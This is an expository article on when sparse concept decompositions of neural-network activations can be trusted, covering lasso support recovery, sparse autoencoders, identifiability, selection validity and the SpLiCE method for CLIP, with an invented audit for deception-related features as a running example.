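# How far to trust sparse concept decompositions whose concepts were selected from data

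## What a sparse concept decomposition is, and the three points at which data select it

A sparse concept decomposition describes something inside a neural network as a weighted sum of a few items from a large pool. The items are usually concepts, such as "French text" or "mentions a dog", and the thing described is usually an activation, the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain trained networks, like these decompositions because six named concepts and their weights are much easier to understand than four thousand raw numbers. Some methods decompose the network's output instead, with combinations of input words as the items, and most of what follows applies to them too.

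Write the activation as a vector $x$ with $N$ entries. Each concept has a direction, a vector $d_j$ of the same length, and the $K$ directions side by side form a matrix $D$, the dictionary. The decomposition is then

$$x = Dz + e,$$

where $z$ holds one weight per concept, nearly all of them zero, and $e$ is the error, whatever the chosen concepts fail to account for. The concepts with non-zero weights make up the support. $K$ is usually much larger than $N$, and a great deal hangs on this. With more directions than dimensions, endlessly many weight vectors can reproduce the same activation, so the activation alone cannot settle which concepts are in it. The demand for few non-zero weights has to settle it.

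The usual reason for wanting a pool larger than the space is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer with $N$ dimensions represents many more than $N$ concepts by giving them overlapping directions. At most $N$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $N$. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. Interference stays small if concepts are sparse, because they are then rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition by training small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it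 stored all five as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is active, with strength $t$, the reading along its own direction is $t$ and the readings along the other two are $-t/2$, so replacing negative readings with zero recovers the concept strengths exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no procedure could distinguish the result from an input with no active concepts.

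Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but rotating perpendicular directions also produces that behavior, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of it superposition explains in a trained model. The large dictionary therefore rests on a reasonable hypothesis, and a method built on that hypothesis will return a large dictionary whether or not the hypothesis holds for the layer being studied.

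### Finding the weights

When the dictionary is already known, the standard way to choose the weights is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for ordinary regression problems. It solves

$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The left-hand term measures misfit, the right-hand term penalises every weight in proportion to its size, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the directions have length one and are mutually perpendicular, each weight is the dot product of $x$ with its direction, moved towards zero by $\lambda$ and stopped at zero if it gets there, so weak concepts drop out. A penalty on squared weights would instead scale every weight down by the same factor and almost never make one exactly zero.

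When concept directions overlap, an activation can have more than one exact decomposition. Suppose an invented layer has two dimensions and three concepts: "French" at (1, 0), "cooking" at (0, 1) and "French recipe" at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written exactly as 1.2 "French" plus 1.6 "cooking", or as 2.0 "French recipe". The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2.8 for the pair and 2.0 for the single concept, so it favors the single concept. With $\lambda = 0.2$ its answer is 1.8 "French recipe", with an error of (0.12, 0.16) because the penalty shrinks the weight. For the activation (1.5, 1.4), the answer is 0.325 "French" plus 1.625 "French recipe". Both answers correctly solve the lasso problem, but they don't show whether the network itself has a unit for French recipes. The lasso finds the right concepts only under certain conditions on the dictionary.

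*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses the lasso in this way on CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions into one shared vector space. The dictionary has 15,000 entries, made up of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after pruning near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder supplies the directions. Bhalla and colleagues allow only non-negative weights, since it is hard to say what "minus tiger" would mean, and tune the penalty so that each picture gets between 5 and 20 concepts. The weights keep much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures, but the rebuilt vectors often come no closer to the originals than vectors built from random directions, so $e$ is not small here. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic content in the embeddings.

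For the inside of a language model nobody has a ready-made vocabulary of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one, together with a fast way of choosing the weights. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'.$$

The encoder on the left scores every item in the dictionary with the matrix $W$, and $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder on the right adds up the columns of $D$, weighted by the remaining scores. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder on a very large sample of activations until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. In the older design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and the training loss includes the lasso's penalty on the sum of absolute weights. In the TopK design, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest scores, so the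 researcher sets the number of active items directly. If an encoder scored the activation (1.2, 1.6) with the three invented directions, the scores would be 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and TopK with $k = 1$ would keep "French recipe".

The lasso solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE encoder does one matrix multiplication and applies a cut-off, which makes it usable on billions of words. It is also cruder, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that such a simple encoder cannot reach the usual sparse-coding solutions even when the dictionary is fixed.

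A feature is one learned direction together with its activation. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude features are live. Researchers chose the dictionary sizes before training, so the sizes are not counts of the concepts in each model.

### Where the data do the choosing

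Data affect the choice of concepts at three points. First, training produces the dictionary from one sample of activations and one random starting point. The encoder (or the lasso) then selects an active set, or support, for each input separately. Finally, a researcher searches the whole dictionary for items relevant to some task and reports a shortlist of a few. A typical SAE study involves all three selections, but SpLiCE does not learn its dictionary from activations.

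In an invented audit, a company wants to know whether its chat model has an internal representation of deception. The auditor collects activations for 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at one layer and trains a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, of which 64 are active on any token. She then gathers 200 transcripts in which the model lied and 200 in which it told the truth, records each feature's highest activation in each transcript, and ranks the features by how far apart the two groups' averages are. She looks through the top thirty. Many respond to apologies or punctuation, but five respond to passages about concealment, and she reports that these five features mark deception.

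A different random seed might have given her a dictionary in which one of the five features was split into three narrower ones. On a particular lie, the active set might contain a narrow feature while the general one stays at zero. Shi and colleagues describe a case of this in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, where a feature that responds to words beginning with S stays at zero on "short" and a feature for that one word is active instead. Different transcripts would have changed the ranking, and with 65,536 candidates, some will separate 400 transcripts by luck. A reader of the auditor's sentence can't see any of this, since it looks like a plain observation about the model.

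The audit is an invented example of a procedure that researchers do use. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the standard method for finding "reasoning features". They ranked all SAE features by the standardised difference in activation between reasoning text and other text, and kept the top 100. They then inserted a few of the words on which each candidate was most active into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active.

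They also offer a reason, which shows how the choice of active sets can bias the shortlist. Suppose reasoning text always contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction, while the content of the reasoning varies and spreads the same total energy (squared length) over 100 other perpendicular directions. Each of those directions then gets a weight of about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the lasso recipe cuts the cue from 1 to 0.8 and sets almost all the small weights to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most about 5.4% of the energy in the varied part survives on average. A ranking by activation difference will then tend to find the cue. The model is deliberately simple and assumes the SAE has a perfect dictionary, so it explains why such a failure is to be expected but doesn't prove that it caused the experimental result.

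A shortlist can also be right. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the pictures in CIFAR100, a standard image dataset, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". They checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. Anyone can verify that count without relying on the decomposition. The auditor can reread her transcripts to confirm that the model lied in them, but she has no comparable way to inspect the model's concept of deception.

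### Stable, identifiable, valid

A result is stable if rerunning the method with a new seed or a new sample finds it again. Selection can be unstable even with few candidates. Tibshirani applied the lasso to data from men with prostate cancer, and it kept three of eight predictors. When he resampled the data 200 times, the middle 90% of the estimates for one of those three, prostate weight, included zero.

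A result is identifiable if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling such as the order of the features or the sign of a direction. A claim of identifiability has to specify which result it covers. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable only if two independent trainings on unlimited data would agree closely on the dictionary and on the weights for almost every input. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the weights. For some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder that uses all the features has an equally accurate alternative with the same dictionary but different active sets on a non-negligible share of inputs.

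Validity is a property of tests and confidence intervals, which are valid if their stated error rates hold even though the data were used to choose the question. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) argue in *Inference conditional on selection* for a strict version, in which a 90% interval should contain the true value at least 90% of the time across all the datasets that would have led the analyst to the same question.

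A decomposition can be stable without being identifiable or valid. Shi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that looked very stable from run to run, until a later study found that the runs agreed because they had all started from the same point. With independent starts, its stability advantage disappeared. An auditor who used the shared start would get the same five features every time, even if quite different dictionaries fitted equally well, and a significance test on the transcripts that selected those features would still overstate their significance.

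A concept can be identifiable and still be hard to select reliably from limited data. Suppose a dictionary of $N$ perpendicular directions is fixed in advance, so that every activation has exactly one set of weights, and we want the direction with the largest average gap between lying and honest transcripts. If the true gaps are 0.50 for one direction and 0.49 for the runner-up, unlimited data would identify the first, but with twenty transcripts the selected direction changes from sample to sample. Because a direction is more likely to be selected when its measured gap is high by chance, an ordinary confidence interval around the selected direction's gap is not valid.

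Validity is the easiest of the three to get by itself. The auditor sets aside half of her transcripts, picks five features using the rest by any method, including hunches, and tests them on the half she set aside. Neufeld and colleagues show that this gives valid answers however informal the selection, provided the two halves are independent. A new seed may still produce five other features, and the dictionary may still be one of many. She has established only that these five directions respond more strongly to lying transcripts of this kind than to honest ones, so a feature for the phrase "to be honest" could pass the test.

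By "five features mark deception", the auditor may mean that the features predict lies in similar transcripts, or that the model uses them when it lies, so that suppressing them would change its behaviour. She may also mean that the model is not deceiving anyone while all five are inactive. A company about to release a model would most like to hear this last claim, but it is the hardest to support, because the dictionary must contain every relevant feature and the encoder must never leave one out when it matters. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the mere presence of information in an activation to an account that predicts the effects of new interventions, and they warn that evidence for one level does not automatically support claims at another. What must be true of the dictionary, the active sets and the shortlist before concepts chosen this way can support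 a claim about a model's safety?

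## When the lasso picks the right concepts from a known vocabulary

The easiest case to analyse is one where the dictionary is already correct. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of $k$ concepts from a known list of $K$, possibly with error added, and we run the lasso on it with that list. Support recovery means that the lasso gives non-zero weights to exactly those $k$ concepts. Statisticians worked out in the 2000s when this happens, for regressions where each column of a data table is a candidate predictor and each row is an observation. In a concept decomposition, the columns are concept directions and the rows are the $N$ entries of the activation. A statistician with too few rows can often collect more, but the network's architecture fixes $N$. Running the network on more text doesn't help either, because each input has its own concept weights.

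### The irrepresentable condition

At the lasso's solution, no small change in a weight can improve the objective. Increasing the weight of concept $j$ slightly improves the fit at a rate equal to the dot product of $d_j$ with the residual $x - Dz$, and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. For a non-zero weight the two rates must balance, and for a zero weight the gain must not exceed the cost:

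$$d_j^\top (x - Dz) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) \ \text{ if } z_j \neq 0, \qquad |d_j^\top (x - Dz)| \le \lambda \ \text{ if } z_j = 0 .$$

(All directions have length one, here and below.) Now suppose there is no error, so that $x = D_S z^*_S$, where $D_S$ holds the directions of the true concepts and $z^*_S$ their true weights. Suppose also that the lasso finds the right concepts with the right signs, and let $s$ be the list of those signs. The first condition then fixes the weights at

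$$z_S = z^*_S - \lambda (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} s ,$$

and the residual is $\lambda D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} s$. By the second condition, no other concept may have a dot product larger than $\lambda$ with this residual. Since $\lambda$ is on both sides it cancels, which leaves

$$\left| d_j^\top D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} s \right| \le 1 \quad \text{for every false concept } j .$$

The irrepresentable condition concerns the weighted sum of true concepts that best approximates the false concept. After flipping the sign of any weight whose true concept has a negative coefficient in the activation, the weights must sum to between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, "French recipe" was exactly 0.6 "French" plus 0.8 "cooking", so the total is 1.4. If the activation had consisted of "French" and "cooking", no value of $\lambda$ would have made the lasso report that pair.

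Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient. If it holds with a margin, the probability of selecting the true model approaches one as the number of rows grows. If it fails, that probability stays below one, even if the analyst can choose the best $\lambda$ with hindsight. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, found the same condition independently and called it neighbourhood stability. The name reflects the fact that the condition holds (at worst with equality) if some small penalty leaves the true set of predictors unchanged.

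The condition is hard to meet when many concepts are active. Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes and counted how many met it. All the matrices met it when there were 8 predictors and one was real. With 256 predictors, 19.5% met it when 32 were real, and none did when 64 were real.

### A false concept that never leaves

In an example with three concepts, the directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, and the activation is $x = d_1 + d_2$, with no error. The third concept, $d_3$, is not in the activation, but its cosine with each of the other two is 0.6. The total for $d_3$ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the condition fails.

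| $\lambda$ | weight of $d_1$ | weight of $d_2$ | weight of $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The dot product of $x$ with $d_3$ is 1.2, against 1 for each true concept, so $d_3$ enters first as $\lambda$ decreases. It then has weight $1.2 - \lambda$ and accounts for part of what the true concepts would have explained. Their dot products with the residual are now $0.28 + 0.6\lambda$, which exceed $\lambda$ only when $\lambda$ is below 0.7. So from 0.7 up to 1.2, the lasso selects only the false concept. Below 0.7 it selects all three, with weights $1 - \lambda/0.7$ for the true concepts and $\lambda/1.4$ for the false one, so no positive $\lambda$ selects just the two true concepts.

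According to Zhao and Yu, the false concept stays in because the penalty shrinks the true weights too far, and a false concept that overlaps with the true ones can make up for some of that shrinkage. They saw this in a simulation with 1,000 observations, where the false predictor was the sum of two-thirds of each of the two true predictors and a little independent noise. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the false predictor first and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, the false predictor's overlaps with the two true ones cancelled, and the lasso could find the right pair.

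An analyst who sees only the report "$d_3$, weight 0.5" has little evidence that the selection is wrong. If $d_3$ were the only true concept, the irrepresentable condition would hold comfortably, with a total of 0.6 for each of the others. The fit is a better clue, because even the best multiple of $d_3$ leaves 28% of the squared length of $x$ unexplained. But this helps only if the analyst expects a nearly perfect fit.

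Discarding small weights is a partial remedy. In the last row of the table, the false weight is 0.05 and the true ones are 0.90, so this would recover the true pair. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) reports that coefficient size can separate the real predictors from the false ones when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the example, this works only when $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the only weight left is the false one.

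### Noise and weak concepts

A small $\lambda$ works only if there is little noise. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, writes the exact requirements for recovery as two inequalities. The first keeps out every false concept by requiring that its irrepresentable total, plus $1/\lambda$ times the noise along its direction, not exceed 1. The second keeps in every true concept by requiring that its weight be larger than the combined effect of shrinkage and noise. Raising $\lambda$ makes the first inequality easier to satisfy but the second harder.

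The second inequality is the minimum-signal condition, and a large dictionary makes it harder to meet. If noise adds a random reading of typical size $\sigma$ along each of 16,384 directions, the largest of those readings will be about $4\sigma$. $\lambda$ has to be at least that large to exclude them all, and it will then usually exclude a real concept with weight $3\sigma$ too. Meinshausen and Bühlmann need a similar lower limit on the strength of real connections, and show that it can't be relaxed in general. The lasso can therefore give zero weight to a concept that is present but weak.

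Choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on new data can select the wrong variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove this for a very simple case, where all variables are independent except for one correlated pair. As the data and the number of variables grow, the probability that the prediction-optimal penalty selects the wrong set goes to one, because it lets in noise variables. A larger penalty fixes the problem in that case. So good reconstruction on held-out data is not evidence that the selected concepts are the right ones.

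### A dictionary of realistic size

How many dimensions does recovery take? Wainwright answers this for dictionaries whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. When the problem is large and there is noise, the lasso recovers the support with probability near one if

$$N > 2k \log(K - k) + k + 1$$

The lasso picks the right concepts with probability near one if $N$ is clearly above a predicted threshold, given a suitable $\lambda$ and true weights that are not too small. The probability is near zero for any $\lambda$ if $N$ is clearly below the threshold. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidates, the success rate rose steeply around the threshold, and more steeply in the larger problems.

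A layer with 768 dimensions might have a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 64 active on each input. For this case the formula gives about 1,300 dimensions, far more than the layer has. Doubling the dictionary would add only about 90 dimensions, because $K$ is inside a logarithm, but doubling the number of active features would double the total to about 2,600. With 768 dimensions, the formula allows about 37 active features.

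Real dictionaries aren't random, so it would be good to have a guarantee that depends only on something measurable in the dictionary at hand. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions, provides one. If the coherence is $\mu$, the total in the irrepresentable condition can be at most $k\mu / (1 - (k-1)\mu)$, and this is below one whenever

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1} .$$

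For 64 active features, $\mu$ has to be below 0.008. No dictionary of this size can achieve that. The Welch bound, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use to study how networks store features, says that $K$ directions in $N$ dimensions must have coherence of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{K - N}{N(K - 1)}} ,$$

which is about 0.035 here. Even a dictionary that reached this minimum, with its directions spread out as evenly as geometry permits, would have the guarantee only up to 14 active features.

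None of this proves that the lasso fails with 64. The coherence guarantee assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all push in the same direction. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) is one of several works to note the cost of that assumption: *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) calls the resulting limits "overly pessimistic". A case from Zhao and Yu shows by how much. Suppose every pair of concepts has the same cosine, 0.5, and ten are active with positive weights. The guarantee would need cosines below 0.053. But the irrepresentable total is $5/5.5$, or about 0.91, so the lasso can recover all ten if there is little enough noise. (This arrangement is possible only when there are no more concepts than dimensions, so it is no model for a large dictionary.)

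Wainwright's count is more worrying because it comes with a proof that the lasso fails below the threshold. But the proof is for random directions, and it treats any error in the selected concepts as a failure, even when the answer has 63 of the 64 true features and one false one. That answer would be excellent for many purposes, but it might not be for an audit that depends on one particular feature.

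### Typical inputs and noiseless activations

Some results allow more active features because they require recovery only for most inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a simple reading procedure that takes the dot product of the activation with every feature direction, subtracts a constant, and replaces negative values with zero. Each feature is either absent or present with strength one. If features switch on independently at random and the dictionary is nearly as evenly spread as possible, this procedure recovers the active set with high probability for up to the order of $N/\log K$ active features. If it has to work for every possible active set, the proven limit for the most evenly spread dictionaries is of order $\sqrt{N}$. For our layer, $N/\log K$ is about 79 and $\sqrt{N}$ is about 28.

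That may look like good news for 64 active features, but "of the order of" leaves out a constant factor. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives a bound with the constants written out, for random directions and the same kind of one-step reading. Without noise, and with an allowed error of $\varepsilon$ in each feature's reading, it is enough to have

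$$N \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\!\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. To distinguish features of strength one from absent features, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.5. With $\delta$ at 5%, the formula asks for about 6,900 dimensions for 64 active features, and for 768 dimensions it allows 7.

This bound is also conservative, but a rough calculation suggests that one-step reading would fail here. With 64 active features in random directions, the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64/768}$, about 0.29. A cut-off halfway between absent and present is only 1.7 standard deviations away, so about 4% of the absent features would cross it, giving nearly 700 false features per input.

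The lasso does better than this because it accounts for what the selected concepts already explain. When there is no noise, we can drop the penalty and look for the exact decomposition with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is called basis pursuit. In the three-concept example, it returns the true pair because the three directions are linearly independent, so only one exact decomposition exists. In the two-dimensional French example, many exact decompositions exist, and basis pursuit returns "French recipe" alone.

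For large random dictionaries, basis pursuit usually works well. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions it needs is roughly proportional to the number of active concepts, up to a logarithmic factor, if the dictionary is suitable. Restricted isometry is one sufficient property, and it matters again for learned dictionaries. With 64 active concepts, $k \log(K/k)$ is about 355, but the constant is unstated, so 768 dimensions might or might not be enough. Wainwright finds that if the dimensions grow in proportion to the dictionary, the number of active concepts can also grow in proportion when there is no noise, but must grow more slowly, by a factor of about $\log K$, when there is.

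The limit on the number of active features varies widely with the result one uses. Coherence-based guarantees cover at most 14 active features for any dictionary of this size, the noisy theory allows about 37 for random directions, and without noise the limit may well be higher than 64. The part of an activation that the dictionary can't express acts like noise in these calculations, so it is worth checking how large that part is before relying on one of the higher limits.

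### SpLiCE, a lasso over words

SpLiCE decomposes CLIP image embeddings using a vocabulary fixed in advance and weights from an actual lasso, so the theory applies quite directly. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate cones in the shared space, so an image embedding can't be built simply by adding text directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, and rescale the results to length one. They then run the lasso with non-negative weights and a $\lambda$ of around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets.

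Requiring non-negative weights relaxes the irrepresentable condition a little. A false concept with a large negative total can no longer enter, so the condition fails only for totals above +1. This doesn't help in the three-concept example, where all the weights were already positive.

SpLiCE typically reports between 5 and 20 active concepts. With its 512-dimensional embeddings and 15,000-entry vocabulary, Wainwright's count would allow about 25 if the word directions were random. But they aren't random, and the embeddings are far from noiseless. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether CLIP embeddings add up by pasting two pictures into one image and fitting its embedding with the embeddings of the two originals. The fitted weights were close to one half each, as hoped, but the cosine between the fit and the real embedding was about 0.76. The part left over was therefore about 65% as long as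 the combined image's embedding, even though the fit was given the two correct pictures.

The penalty is also large for embeddings of length one. An embedding made of ten perpendicular concepts in equal amounts would have weights of 0.32, and $\lambda = 0.25$ would reduce each to 0.07. With sixteen such concepts, the penalty would reduce every weight to zero.

Bhalla and colleagues list conditions under which a sparse decomposition exists: images contain few concepts, CLIP encodes only those concepts, it encodes them linearly, and its image and text encoders agree. They say these conditions need not hold exactly in practice. Even if they did, the decomposition might not be unique, and the lasso might not find it.

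The practical results are nonetheless good. Images from the SUN397 dataset were classified with 66% accuracy using embeddings rebuilt from 20 to 35 concepts per picture, compared with 67% using the original embeddings. Accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC2007, where the loss was largest. In a user study with twenty ImageNet pictures, participants rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the images and more informative than those of two other concept-based methods. In a dataset of cars from 1991 to 2012, the average weights of "convertible" and "yellow" also generally followed the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars from year to year.

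These are good reasons to use SpLiCE to summarise a large set of pictures, but they are weaker evidence that the words selected for one picture are the concepts in its embedding. Classification requires only that the rebuilt vector point in roughly the right direction, and different sets of words can produce such a vector. When Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary of 10,000 words from another collection of captions, it performed almost exactly as well as 10,000 words from the first.

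### What near-synonyms do

SpLiCE's vocabulary excludes pairs of concepts with a cosine above 0.9, but very similar concepts can remain. Subtracting the average moves the directions further apart. In a test on 71 pairs of antonyms, it lowered the average cosine from 0.72 to 0.14. But the spread around 0.14 was 0.22, so even among antonyms a fair number of pairs probably exceed one third, the limit of the coherence guarantee for just two active concepts.

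Suppose "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine of 0.9 after centring (the numbers are invented), and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A picture of a living room has a dot product of 0.50 with "sofa" and 0.47 with "couch". The lasso gives "sofa" a weight of 0.25 and "couch" zero. For a second picture, with dot products of 0.50 and 0.49, it gives them weights of 0.18 and 0.08. A third picture has 0.47 with "sofa" and 0.50 with "couch", and only "couch" gets a weight. CLIP represents nearly the same thing each time, but someone tracking "sofa" would see its weight go from 0.25 to 0.18 to zero.

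This is harmless if a person reads the list and understands that the words go together, but it matters when someone uses a single word as a measurement or tries to delete a concept. To remove the influence of land backgrounds from a bird classifier, Bhalla and colleagues set "forest" to zero, along with "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on the hardest group, waterbirds photographed on land, rose from 48% to 60%. When they removed "glasses" or "eyewear" from pictures of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%. A related word that stayed in the decomposition, such as "sunglasses", could account for part of the remaining accuracy.

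Other CLIP methods handle related words differently. *SCoCCA* (2026) keeps the lasso but builds its concept dictionary another way, so the same condition applies to the overlaps in that dictionary. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes directions found in CLIP's weights rather than image embeddings. It uses a greedy search that adds one concept at a time, with a bonus for concepts that cohere with those already chosen. One of its lists contains "triple crochet", "fleece", "deep felt" and "feltzes". Because the bonus favours words that fit together, the fact that these words suggest a single theme is no extra evidence that the theme is right.

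Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, study vocabularies in which some words are more general than others. An ordinary sparse method treats "animal", "mammal" and "cat" as separate candidates, so it can explain a picture of a cat by "cat" alone, or include a concept from an unrelated branch, such as "vehicle". Nguyen et al. instead replace each word's direction with the difference between it and its parent's direction in a hierarchy, so that "polar bear" represents what distinguishes a polar bear from other bears. They then search for a path from the top of the hierarchy down. In their experiments, this found more of the correct concepts and fewer wrong ones than existing methods, with competitive classification accuracy. The recovery proof assumes that the true concepts form one such path, which is reasonable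 for a picture of one object, but a picture of a cat on a sofa needs two paths.

A more difficult case for SpLiCE is a false word that overlaps with several true ones, as $d_3$ did. For pictures of curly-coated retrievers, the leading concepts included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues regard this as a perfect description, since the dogs are black retrievers with poodle-like fur. The concepts do describe the dogs well, but a reader who took them as a literal list of what the pictures show would wrongly conclude that there was a poodle.

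They also found that "doll" was the seventh most common concept for the ImageNet class "kimono", although every picture showed a real person. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. That may be correct, but the lasso could also select "doll" for embeddings with no doll-related content if the direction for "doll" were close enough to a sum of the directions for, say, "costume", "face" and "Japanese". One could check this by fitting the direction for "doll" with those of the other concepts reported for the pictures and adding up the weights. If the total is above one, we should expect "doll" to appear even with an unbiased model.

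## When a learned dictionary is the only one that fits

SpLiCE starts from words whose directions are already known, while an SAE has to find both the directions and the weights from a sample of activations alone. Without sparsity, this problem has no single answer, because applying any invertible linear map to the directions and its inverse to the weights gives exactly the same activations. Mixing sparse weights usually makes them dense, so requiring sparsity rules out nearly all of these alternatives.

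Some alternatives always survive. Listing the directions in another order changes nothing of substance. Doubling a direction and halving its weights leaves every activation the same, and so does reversing a direction along with the sign of its weights. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every direction length one, which leaves order and sign free. (If weights can't be negative, the sign is fixed too, but a concept with both positive and negative strengths then needs two opposite features.)

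### Lines, planes and sample sizes

If each activation contains exactly one of $K$ concepts, the activations lie on $K$ lines through the origin. A dictionary of $K$ directions that reproduces them using one concept each must then have a direction along every line. If each activation contains two concepts, the activations lie on planes, one for each pair of concepts. The plane for "French" and "cooking" crosses the plane for "French" and "poetry" along a single line, which gives the direction of "French".

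Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extended this to any number $k$ of active concepts. They assume that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which means that two different sets of weights, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, never produce the same activation. Any $2k$ directions are therefore linearly independent, so the layer needs at least $2k$ dimensions. They also assume $k+1$ randomly drawn activations for every combination of $k$ concepts. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, using at most $k$ concepts for each activation, is the original one up to order and scale. The competing dictionary need not satisfy the spark condition, so the theorem applies to the output of any learning algorithm that achieves such a fit.

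Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition when the layer has at least $2k$ dimensions, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. But for 16,384 concepts with 64 active at a time, the theorem also requires about $10^{182}$ activations, and the auditor in the earlier example had 500 million. Hillar and Sommer point out that in computer experiments dictionary learning succeeds with less data than their estimates call for.

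An easier problem needs a much smaller sample. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes as many concepts as dimensions, no noise, and concepts that switch on independently at random. In any competing decomposition, the list of a concept's weights across the sample must be a mixture of the true lists. A mixture of two lists with different non-zero positions nearly always has more non-zero entries than either, so the true lists are the sparsest. The number of activations needed is about $N \log N$, up to a constant factor, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, $N \log N$ is about 5,100. When concepts are very rare, no method could succeed with fewer activations, because every concept has to appear at least once.

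Finding the unique dictionary is harder than knowing that it exists. Spielman and colleagues propose an efficient algorithm and prove that it works for up to the order of $\sqrt{N}$ active concepts. The proof needs the order of $N^2 \log^2 N$ activations, or about 26 million for 768 dimensions if the constant is one. It also assumes that the dictionary has as many concepts as dimensions, which rules out superposition, the reason people train SAEs.

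Garfinkle and Hillar return to large dictionaries and allow noise. Their theorem requires each concept to be the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. A set of $K$ combinations can achieve this, so not every combination has to appear, although the proof still needs an enormous number of activations from each one in the set. If the error in the fit is small, the error in the recovered directions is then at most proportional to it. If the error in the fit is larger, distinct concepts can merge. For example, take two perpendicular concepts that never occur together, each with strength one. A single feature halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), reproduces each with an error of 0.71, so a dictionary with that feature is acceptable if errors of this size are allowed.

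If the learned dictionary is larger than the true one, each surplus feature can remove $r - 1$ true concepts from the theorem's guarantee, where $r$ is the number of combinations in the proof that include each concept. With 16,384 true concepts and $r = 64$, a surplus of 261 features, or 1.6%, leaves no guarantee. With $r = 2$, the smallest possible value, each surplus feature can remove one concept. Nobody knows the true number of concepts for a language model, so this sensitivity to surplus features is a real weakness in any appeal to the theorem.

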